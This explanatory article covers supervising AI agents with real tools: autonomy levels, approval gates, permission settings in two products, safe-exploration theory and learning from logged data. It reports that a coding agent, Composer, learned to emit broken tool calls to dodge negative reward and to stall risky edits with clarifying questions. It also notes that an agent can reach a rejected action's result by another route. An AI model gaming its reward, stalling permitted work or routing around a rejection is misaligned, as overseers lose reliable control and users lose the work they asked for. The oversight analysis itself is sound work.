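# Keeping AI Agents with Real Tools in Supervised Advisory Roles

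## How advisory, supervised and autonomous agents differ

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions one after another in pursuit of a goal or reward. Some agents control machinery, such as pumps and cooling fans. Others, built on language models, run commands on a computer, edit files, change settings or submit forms. Because these actions alter real systems, an agent can do damage both while it is still learning and after its release. A common precaution is to limit its role. An advisory agent only recommends actions, which a person carries out, changes or ignores. A supervised agent acts itself, but a person or a checking program must first approve some or all of its actions. An autonomous agent acts without prior approval.

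Grading machines in this way is older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely to the levels of driving automation for cars. Recent scales for AI agents also distinguish what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare the agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval before starting it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

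### An agent that maintains a database

Suppose an agent maintains a company's database of orders and customer records. It finds and speeds up slow queries, merges duplicate records, and fills gaps left by a failed import. Its tools are the software it uses to act. One reads tables, another changes them, and a third restores backups. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation, such as whether to add an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches) when a query runs slowly.

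If the company trains the agent by reinforcement learning, a training program scores each action with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. The program might award a point for every query that gets faster. But deleting old orders also makes queries faster, so the program would reward that too. Deleting orders from a practice copy only wastes time, but deleting them in the live environment, meaning the real system whose changes affect people, property or data outside the test, would destroy the company's order history.

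### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An agent might learn on a simulated database, on a copy of the real one, from logs of what human administrators did, or on the live system. Only the last of these exposes customers to the mistakes it makes while learning.

The systems an agent can reach depend on its tools, credentials and network connections. An agent with a read-only login cannot delete a table, however bad its policy. Reach and autonomy can vary independently. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has only a calculator but may run all day in the background without supervision, and another that has many powerful tools but may repeatedly stop to ask for feedback.

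Who carries out its actions? Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of agents that help run online services, grade each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. They write *A*ₜ^allowed for the set of actions open to the agent at time *t* without such a decision. If the policy's choice *d*ₜ is an action *a*ₜ, then *a*ₜ must belong to that set:

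*d*ₜ = *a*ₜ ⟹ *a*ₜ ∈ *A*ₜ^allowed

An advisory database agent may not run any command that changes data, while a fully autonomous one may run any command its credentials permit. More evidence can help an agent choose better among the commands it may run, but it does not expand what the agent may run, so an agent that is very sure of its diagnosis has no more authority than one that is guessing.

The last question is whether the agent keeps learning after release. A developer can freeze the policy at release or keep updating it from use. The answers to these four questions vary independently. For example, one company may train its agent entirely in simulation and then give it the administrator's password, while another may train its agent on live use every day and never let it change a file.

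### The stages from offline testing to full autonomy

The usual path to release widens the agent's reach and hands it more of the work, one stage at a time.

In offline testing, the database agent works on a copy or on recorded data and has no route to the live system. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, puts such an agent at its lowest level, which allows no production access, no sensitive data and no tools that change anything. As long as the isolation holds, the agent cannot damage live records. However, the copy may contain real customer details that leak, or the company may trust the agent because of a good test score when it has never faced a fault that arose on its own in a working system.

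Shadow running connects the agent to live data while the existing administrators continue to do the work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a stage in which the agent records what it would have done and the surrounding software blocks every change. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, lists the faults this exposes: missing data, fragile connections between systems, false alarms, and corrections that employees had been making without telling anyone. The agent cannot alter a record, but it can now leak live data, and a badly written query can slow the database for everyone. Because the agent's changes are never made, shadow running also doesn't show what they would have caused.

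At the advice stage, the agent recommends that an administrator merge 400 duplicate records, and the administrator decides whether to run the command. The agent's errors can still reach the database if the administrator trusts a bad recommendation. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil describe a deployed system that stays at this stage. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. Its developers judge it capable of carrying out tasks under supervision, but they limit it to advice because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent ground truth and nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

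With an approval gate, the agent prepares a command but can run it only after a person or program approves it. The agent can now act on its mistakes if the administrator approves a merge that joins two different customers, or if the gate covers the merge tool but misses another tool with the same effect. ExxonMobil has a similar system to the database agent at this level too. It finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, reads job logs to diagnose them, and starts "backfill" jobs to fill them. Its developers consider it technically able to run the whole sequence alone, but they keep a supervisor over it because an unchecked backfill can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. They also justify letting it act at all by saying that its repairs are reversible. That is in tension with their warning, because undoing a backfill does not by itself undo what other programs did with the bad data in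 the meantime.

Under bounded autonomy, the agent acts without asking, within externally enforced limits. The database agent might add and remove indexes freely, change at most a hundred rows an hour, and delete nothing. Zhao and colleagues would require such an agent to use only reversible actions that people have approved in advance, to try each change on a small part of the system first, and to have a stop switch. The limits can also vary by environment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer clusters, in which an agent may make changes freely in development, must notify someone in pre-release, and needs approval in production, where the design blocks deletions altogether. An agent can still do harm within its limits. It could wrongly change a hundred rows every hour until somebody notices, or make a series of index changes that look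 harmless but together bring the database to a halt. Responsibility also shifts. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at this level of autonomy to come more often from the design of the goal and the limits than from mistakes in execution.

The only outside limit on a fully autonomous agent is its credentials. The agent decides what the database needs and does it, and at worst it could delete the database and its backups. Many published scales do not include this level of autonomy. The top level in Zhao and colleagues is a bounded agent, and the top level in *CAGE-1* covers only approved workflows under continuous monitoring.

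### The stages in two products

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before they needed human intervention, and 47% ran fewer than five. These counts do not show what the person had to decide, and products differ considerably in how they divide decisions between the person and the agent.

PegasusAI Studio is a web service in which scientists use AI agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for these agents. At the lowest level, "assist", the agent can explain and suggest, but the user makes every edit. Under "approve", the agent does the work itself and stops for confirmation before the riskier steps. Under "autopilot", it does the work without ever stopping for confirmation.

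The default setting, "approve", in practice mixes two stages. The agent may read logs and edit files inside the user's own project folders without asking, which is bounded autonomy. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise alter the file that holds its own permissions. It also needs approval for every computation it submits to the cluster, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The agent runs under the user's identity, so it has no privileges that the user lacks. In one case, a reconstruction of the first black-hole image had failed twice. The agent traced the failure to missing software images, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the computation, and all 55 jobs succeeded.

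The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that the agent can carry it out reliably without correction. To collect that evidence, the Studio now records what happens after each failed run. When the developers wrote about the Studio, they had no user feedback to evaluate, and the users were mainly themselves and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. The Studio is therefore weak evidence that its arrangement of permissions prevents harm, though it is a good example of how to arrange them.

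GitLab, a software development platform, lets administrators set permissions for each tool rather than for the whole agent. *Agent tool governance* describes three settings. With "always allow", the tool runs without a prompt. With "always ask", the agent pauses and the user sees a card that names the tool, describes the action, and has buttons to approve or reject it. With "always deny", the platform hides the tool from the agent. A database agent set up this way could read tables freely, need approval to change one, and have no deletion tool, so a single agent would be at several stages at once.

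After a rejection, the agent may try another approach, so rejecting an action does not necessarily prevent its result. The documentation for these settings, which are still in beta, also contradicts itself about defaults. One table gives "always ask" for tools that write or delete, while a later passage gives "always allow" for any tool without a configured rule. An administrator would do well to test which default applies. As a precaution, the platform gives the agent no tools if the permission service keeps failing.

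Cloud providers recommend sorting actions in a similar way. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions by impact and reversibility into those that run automatically, those that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. It also warns against approval queues without a time limit, because an agent can stall indefinitely when no reviewer is available.

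### Learning after release

A frozen model, one whose developers stop adjusting it after training, can still act autonomously, though people sometimes assume it is safe or passive. Freezing fixes the model's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, but the model can still encounter situations that never arose in training. Suppose a frozen database agent finds the disk full for the first time. The policy still yields an action, perhaps deleting old logs, and if the agent has the right credentials and no gate blocks the action, the logs are deleted. Such an agent is fully autonomous. Freezing does prevent trial-and-error training on live records, and it keeps the policy in use the same as the one that passed the tests.

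Even that second benefit weakens if the agent keeps notes. An agent with a frozen model can store past incidents and consult them later, which changes its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues point out that a stored procedure can become unsafe after the system changes, and that a wrong diagnosis, once stored, can appear to support the next one.

The opposite case is a model that learns all the time and only advises. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. According to Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company puts a new version in front of users and collects the data for the next training step every 1.5 to 2 hours. A simplified version of the reward shows how this works. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence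 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Training therefore pushes the policy to stay silent below that threshold. The company reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Tab explores on real users, but each experiment is a line of code that somebody can ignore, so most failures cost only a distraction. The remaining risk is a plausible bug that the programmer accepts, and this reward would count it as a success.

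The same company also trains an agent that both acts and keeps learning. Composer edits code and runs terminal commands, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. Learning produced odd behaviour in the product itself. The training process had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers noticed the resulting fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward. This is the company's own account, but it shows why test results for one version of a learning agent may not apply to the version in use later the same day.

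### What the evidence has to answer

Settings and levels describe what designers intend, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked at what 22 systems built on language models had done in evaluations. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, two changed a system on their own within fixed bounds, and none worked behind an approval gate. The survey excludes general coding agents, so it doesn't cover all agents with real tools, but within its field there is the least evidence about the agents with the most authority. The two that made changes were Nissist, which its developers tested with 20 engineers on five incidents, and STRATUS, which its developers tested on interactive benchmarks. Neither has a controlled comparison from production. The only one in the survey is for Narya, an earlier system that had a narrow set of preventive actions on virtual machines, and its developers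 followed it for fifteen months.

Requiring approval for deletions protects a company's database only if the agent has no way to delete data without that approval and the reviewer notices bad requests.

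## What theory says about exploring safely

An approval gate can stop a bad action, but it does not teach the agent which actions are bad. A learning agent finds that out largely by acting. Suppose the database agent has only rebuilt indexes one at a time. Its records contain nothing about rebuilding them all at once, which might be faster or might lock every customer out. The agent can keep to the familiar method and perhaps miss a better one, or it can try the new method and risk locking customers out. Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them while avoiding unacceptable harm.

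Ordinary trial and error works because most mistakes do little lasting harm. Theorists measure its success by regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and what a better policy would have collected. The usual test is whether a learning algorithm's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If an agent slows a database for an hour, that hour barely changes its average regret over 10,000 hours. But if it deletes the order history and the backups, every later hour is worse too, so its average regret never shrinks to zero.

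*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most formal guarantees for trial and error assume every mistake is recoverable. Some assume that actions have no lasting effect, others that every action is reversible, and others that the environment resets at the start of each episode. A practice copy that an administrator restores every night fits the last assumption, but a live database doesn't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way that guarantees can ignore irreversible mistakes, which is to compare the agent only with the best anyone could still do from its present position. By that measure, an agent that has destroyed the database scores well, because nobody could do better with what remains.

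### Limits on average cost

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential choice. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, which earns a reward and leads, with some element of chance, to a new state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unwanted events and a limit on that cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form. For a policy π, the expected reward and expected cost are

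*J*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] and *J*_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later amounts count for less. The task is to

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*.

Let the cost be 1 for every accident and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and set *d* at 0.01 accidents per episode. For the database agent, an episode might be one night of maintenance and an accident the loss of a customer's records. Over 10,000 episodes, the limit allows an expected 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 accidents. If each night carries an independent 1% chance of one accident, the agent is within its limit but has only a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 nights without an accident (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

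Because the constraint applies to an average, the best permitted policy may have to choose at random. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.01 accidents a night and the agent has only two maintenance methods. The quick one earns 10 points a night and causes 0.02 accidents on average, while the careful one earns 4 points and causes none. The agent does best by tossing a fair coin each night, which averages 7 points and 0.01 accidents but means using a method twice as dangerous as the limit on about half of all nights.

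Designers can choose stricter constraints. They can require that total cost stay under a threshold with a given probability, or that no single step exceed a limit. They can also set *d* to zero. Since accidents can't have negative cost, an average of zero means accidents have probability zero. But the agent can't learn from this constraint which actions cause accidents.

That gap shows up in the most common training method, which puts a price λ on cost and trains the agent on the reward *r* − λ*c*. After each round, the training program adjusts the price:

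λ ← λ + α(*J*_c − *d*),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent is causing 0.05 accidents per episode against a limit of 0.01, and α is 100, the price rises by 4. The price goes up only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so on a live system the accidents themselves would be the training signal. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, accordingly class this method among those that encourage a policy to respect its limits but cannot guarantee that it will. Someone who already has a complete model of a small environment can calculate the best policy without any trial and error, but then there is nothing left to explore.

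### How a shield works

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's actions when a model of the environment marks them as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank. The agent has to learn how to save energy, and nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

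The designers begin with a safety rule that the 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. They write this rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always or at the next step. A program then turns the rule into a small state machine that detects any breach.

They then need a model of the tank. It can be crude and leave out the heater, but it must allow for every way the real tank's water level might change. Here it consists of a few bounds: each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.

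A program computes which actions are safe from the rule and the model. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits, and it finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rule forever. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and solving it shows that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would bring 93 litres to 99 but would fill the tank from 94. The shield has to act this early because the controller may no longer be allowed to close the valve by the time the tank is nearly full.

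When the agent runs, the shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second kind also works on an agent that has finished training. But an agent whose unsafe choices never take effect may go on making them, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that this kind of shield must stay in place after training.

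As long as the environment does only what the model allows, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. This is a certainty rather than a high probability, and it holds for any learning algorithm, however badly it learns. The shield also forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could turn that action into a breach.

All of this depends on the model. Suppose someone fits a stronger pump that delivers 3 litres a second, and nobody updates the bounds. The shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres, but 9 litres may now come in and overflow the tank. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues excludes a breach only until the environment does something the model ruled out. With a more cautious model that allowed for 3 litres a second from the start, the shield would have forbidden opening the valve above 90 litres. But more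 caution leaves the agent with fewer permitted actions, and a model that allowed the water to do anything would leave no safe ones. Su and colleagues similarly warn that, in power grids, methods that satisfy hard limits in theory may still violate them in use because simulation models differ from the real system.

The rule can also be incomplete. The tank's rule doesn't cover temperature, so the agent may save energy by letting the water go cold. Setting a few bounds on flow rates is also much easier than listing everything a command might do to a company's servers. For example, a rule against deleting database tables would miss a command that blanks every row.

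### Widening a region known to be safe

Sometimes engineers have no model of the environment, only a setting they know works. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from such a setting and cautiously tests others near it. SafeOpt uses noisy measurements to look for the setting *x* with the highest value of an unknown function *f*(*x*), while trying never to test a setting whose value falls below a safety threshold *h*.

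The algorithm relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimated value μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is small near settings it has tested and large far from them. These produce a confidence interval, μ(*x*) ± √β σ(*x*), where β controls how cautious the interval is. Call its lower end ℓ(*x*). The algorithm also needs a number *L*, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much *f* can change per unit of distance. If the value at *x* is at least ℓ(*x*), then the value at another setting *x*′ is at least ℓ(*x*) − *L*|*x* − *x*′|. So *x*′ joins the safe region when

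ℓ(*x*) − *L*|*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*

for some *x* already in it.

Suppose the database agent is tuning the size of a memory cache, and the database must answer at least 100 queries a second. The current size, 8 GB, is known to be safe, and the engineers are confident that changing the cache by 1 GB never changes the speed by more than 10 queries a second. After a first measurement, the interval at 8 GB is 120–160. The lower end is 20 above the threshold, so the agent may move 20 ÷ 10 = 2 GB in either direction, and anything from 6 to 10 GB is safe to test. More measurements at 8 GB narrow the interval to 130–150, which extends the safe region to 5–11 GB. The agent then tests 11 GB and gets an interval of 125–145. Sizes within 2.5 GB of 11 GB are therefore safe too, which extends the region to 13.5 GB.

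SafeOpt next tests the setting with the widest interval among the safe settings that might beat the best so far or enlarge the region. Every test stays inside the region, so each one is safe with high probability, even during learning. Sui and colleagues also prove that the search converges on the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the target as the optimum within the largest safe region that connects to the starting point. If speed drops below 100 between 15 and 18 GB and then climbs gradually to 300 at 40 GB, the agent will never find the higher peak.

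The weak point is *L*. If speed can really change by 20 queries a second per gigabyte, a 13 GB cache that the agent has marked safe might handle only 125 − 40 = 85 queries a second. A very large *L* avoids that error but slows the search. With *L* at 50, the lower bound of 130 at 8 GB would let the agent move only 0.6 GB. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that a worst-case constant fixed in advance is typically so large that the safe region can barely grow. To avoid this, some popular versions of SafeOpt leave the constant out when computing the safe region, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes. They then depend entirely on the statistical model's intervals being right. The original design also never removes a setting from the safe region, even one added because of a misleading early measurement.

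SafeOpt suits problems with a few adjustable numbers. A 9 GB cache is close to an 8 GB one, but the distance between "add an index" and "drop a table" is less clear.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap

The tank's shield needs a rule and a model, and SafeOpt needs a safe starting point and a limit on how fast things change. The problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows why some such help is necessary. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't undo either.

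If two worlds differ only in which of two actions is good and which is ruinous, the agent sees exactly the same things in both until it acts. It must therefore choose the first action with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of ruin is *p* in the world where the first action is bad and 1 − *p* in the other, so in at least one world it is a half or more. More computing power does not help, because the agent has no information about which world it is in. Refusing to act helps only if the agent already knows that waiting is safe, and even then it gives up the good outcome permanently.

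The argument rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but it does not show that any particular agent will fall into a trap. Human administrators usually learn from other people, rather than from experience, that they shouldn't delete a database. A language model trained on accounts of lost databases has some of this knowledge too, though not in a form that the theorems can use directly.

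Researchers can also supply the knowledge as a policy that is already safe. Plaut and colleagues cite algorithms that learn in constrained decision processes while staying within limits that are unknown at first. These algorithms start from a policy that satisfies the limits by some margin, and they observe the safety costs in an environment that resets periodically. If nobody can provide a safe policy or a sound model, the remaining option is to let the agent ask someone who knows.

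### An agent that assumes the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealised agent with a mentor, who may be a person or an existing safe policy. The agent has many world-models, each a hypothesis about how its actions affect the world, and updates their probabilities as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.

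This makes the agent reluctant to try anything new, since some model in the set may predict that a new action ends badly, so the mentor explores instead. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when the reward it estimates the mentor would obtain exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, or whenever that worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result concerns any event *E* that has not yet happened, such as the loss of the whole order history. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at least

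1 − (1 − β)/(*c*_E *w*(μ)).

Here *w*(μ) is the probability the agent initially gave the true model of the world. The proof imagines a copy of that model, identical except that reward stops permanently once *E* happens, and *c*_E is the copy's initial probability divided by *w*(μ). Until *E* happens, the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy therefore stays in the agent's set of models, and causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor, without needing to be told what *E* is or that it is bad.

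A useful guarantee can require a β very close to 1. If *c*_E *w*(μ) is 0.001, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, since the formula gives a negative number. A 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over.

These results require the agent's candidate mentor policies to include the mentor's real one, just as its world-models must include the true world, but the mentor need not be wise or careful. This limits the guarantee, because if the mentor deletes the order history, *E* has happened and the theorem no longer protects against a repeat. The performance results also don't establish when the agent will perform well or stop asking, and the general version of the agent requires too much computation to run.

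### An agent that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a simpler agent and obtain rates. In their model the payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given input *x*ₜ and action *y*ₜ. The chance of surviving all *T* steps is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

*R*_T = ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, π^m(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ),

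where π^m is the mentor's policy. A low average risk is not enough here. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. The total regret has to approach zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, since in reality one learns only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation, and the agent then takes that action. To apply this advice in other situations, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, which says that advice that was right for one input is nearly right for a similar one. The loss is at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs.

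Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and picks the correct action in each independently, so the agent can't use advice about one section to learn the correct action in another.

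With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, at least 9,000 sections receive no advice, and the agent guesses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The way around this is to assume that the mentor's behaviour has a learnable pattern. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough, by standard measures of complexity, for ordinary online learning. For one of these measures, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm then follows a standard learning method, but asks the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor gave the action the algorithm now proposes. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking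 about unfamiliar inputs keeps each mistake small. Both the total regret and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks approach zero as *T* grows.

How quickly they do so depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the number of questions grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For a million steps and *n* = 1, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100,000. For *n* = 10, they come to 0.52 and about 720,000, which would mean asking on nearly three steps in four. These are upper bounds on growth, not forecasts, but they give little reassurance about an agent working in a setting as varied as a company's computer systems.

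This result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and an agent could do that without accomplishing anything useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends it to reward, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with the mentor from the same starting state, so if the agent ruins its position, the reward it loses at every later step counts against it. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate of questions both approach zero. The paper also describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do better than its mentor and reach the best possible reward. That requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

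In all of these theorems, the mentor is always available, answers every question according to a fixed policy, and chooses the action. Plaut, Zhu and Russell add that the mentor should almost always be safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. An administrator at an approval gate judges actions the agent proposes rather than choosing them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never have taken those actions themselves. The proofs therefore support handing the decision to a competent person in unfamiliar situations more than they support asking that person to approve the agent's plan.

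The methods differ most in what somebody must know before the agent's first action.

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision process, solved from a complete model | All transition probabilities, rewards and costs | Highest expected reward with expected cost of at most *d* | Finished policy; no trial and error needed |
| Constrained decision process, learned with a price on cost | The limit *d* and a measurable cost | None for any single step; at best, average cost settles within *d* | Finished policy only |
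| Constrained decision process, learned from a safe policy | A policy that meets the limits with room to spare, observable costs, periodic resets | The agent respects the limits while it learns | Training and finished policy |
| Shield | A complete safety rule and a model that allows for everything the environment can do | The agent never breaks the rule while the model holds | Training and finished policy, if the shield stays on |
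| SafeOpt | A safe starting setting, a threshold, a valid *L* and reliable confidence intervals | Each test is safe with high probability; the search approaches the best setting it can reach safely | Training and finished policy |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Collections of models that include the true world and the mentor's policy | The agent probably never causes a new kind of event by its own choice; its reward eventually matches the mentor's or better | Safety from the first step; reward only in the long run |
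| Agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs | The class of policies the mentor's belongs to, a way to measure similarity, and an almost always safe mentor | Added risk over the mentor's, and the share of steps with a question, approach zero as the run gets longer | The whole run, including learning, but weak for short runs |

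## What logged data and shadow running can show

Few organisations can spare a mentor for every unfamiliar situation, but many have years of records showing what competent people did. The company with the database agent may have logs of every command its administrators ran, and a hospital has charts of every dose its doctors gave. Developers can use these records to train an agent and estimate how well it would perform, without connecting it to a live system.

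### Learning from records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, and the agent takes no actions of its own until training is over. Each record contains a situation, the action somebody took, the reward, and the next situation. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the central difficulty as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the administrators whose actions were recorded, the policy must sometimes act differently from them, so the training program has to estimate the results of choices they seldom or never made.

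Estimates for untried commands are the least reliable, and picking the action with the highest estimate favors those the program overrates. Suppose ten untried commands are all useless, but the program overrates some and underrates others. It will pick the one it overrates most. An agent learning by trial and error would run that command, get a poor reward and lower its estimate, but an agent in offline training can't run the command, so the error goes uncorrected.

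In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that policies learned from records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The algorithm had no records of very sick patients who went untreated, so it rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

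One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, or to lower the estimated value of actions with little support in the records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses the second approach to recommend steroid treatment, and includes the caveat that this reduces overestimation but does not remove the bias in how doctors chose whom to treat. With either approach, the policy can improve only on choices people have already made.

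### Estimating results from someone else's decisions

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data produced by another. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For *N* patients with outcomes *R*ₙ, the estimated value of a new policy π_e is

*V̂*(π_e) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ, where *w*ₙ = ∏ₜ π_e(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_b(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

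Here π_b is the doctors' policy, and each fraction compares how likely the two policies were to choose the recorded action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ.

Imagine a hospital where doctors choose once per patient between treatments A and B. Of 1,000 patients, 800 received A and 700 of them recovered, while 200 received B and 120 recovered. A new policy would give A to 20% of patients and B to 80%, at random. Each A patient then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each B patient a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. With recovery counted as 1 and death as 0, the estimate is

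(700 × 0.25 + 120 × 4)/1,000 = 65.5%.

Since 82% of patients recovered under the doctors, the hospital would presumably drop the new policy. But suppose the doctors had mostly kept B for patients who looked severely ill, and nobody wrote down how ill a patient looked. The full picture might be this:

| Patients | Received A | Recovered with A | Received B | Recovered with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
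| Mildly ill | 760 | 684 (90%) | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Severely ill | 40 | 16 (40%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |

B is better for both groups, and the new policy would actually save 88% of patients. The policy looked bad because doctors gave B mainly to people who were more likely to die whichever treatment they received. Severity is a confounder here, meaning it influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

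If the records included severity, the hospital could calculate the weights separately for each severity group and would get the right answer, 88%. But each mildly ill patient who received B would then have a weight of 0.8/0.05 = 16. These 40 patients would contribute 640 of the 880 weighted recoveries, and if four of them had died, the estimate would fall by 6.4 percentage points.

Real treatment records have the same gap. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, note that these methods assume the records contain every such factor, which is rarely true because clinicians often don't record their overall impression of a patient. No statistical test can settle whether a confounder is missing, according to Gottesman and colleagues, so someone who knows the disease has to judge.

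If no doctor had ever given B to a mildly ill patient, π_b would be zero for that choice and the records would contain no evidence about it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. This problem is severe in logs from an automatic controller. The controller's inputs are recorded, so fewer unrecorded factors affect its choices than a doctor's. But if it always responds to a full disk by deleting temporary files, its logs contain no evidence about any other response.

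### Why long sequences use up the data

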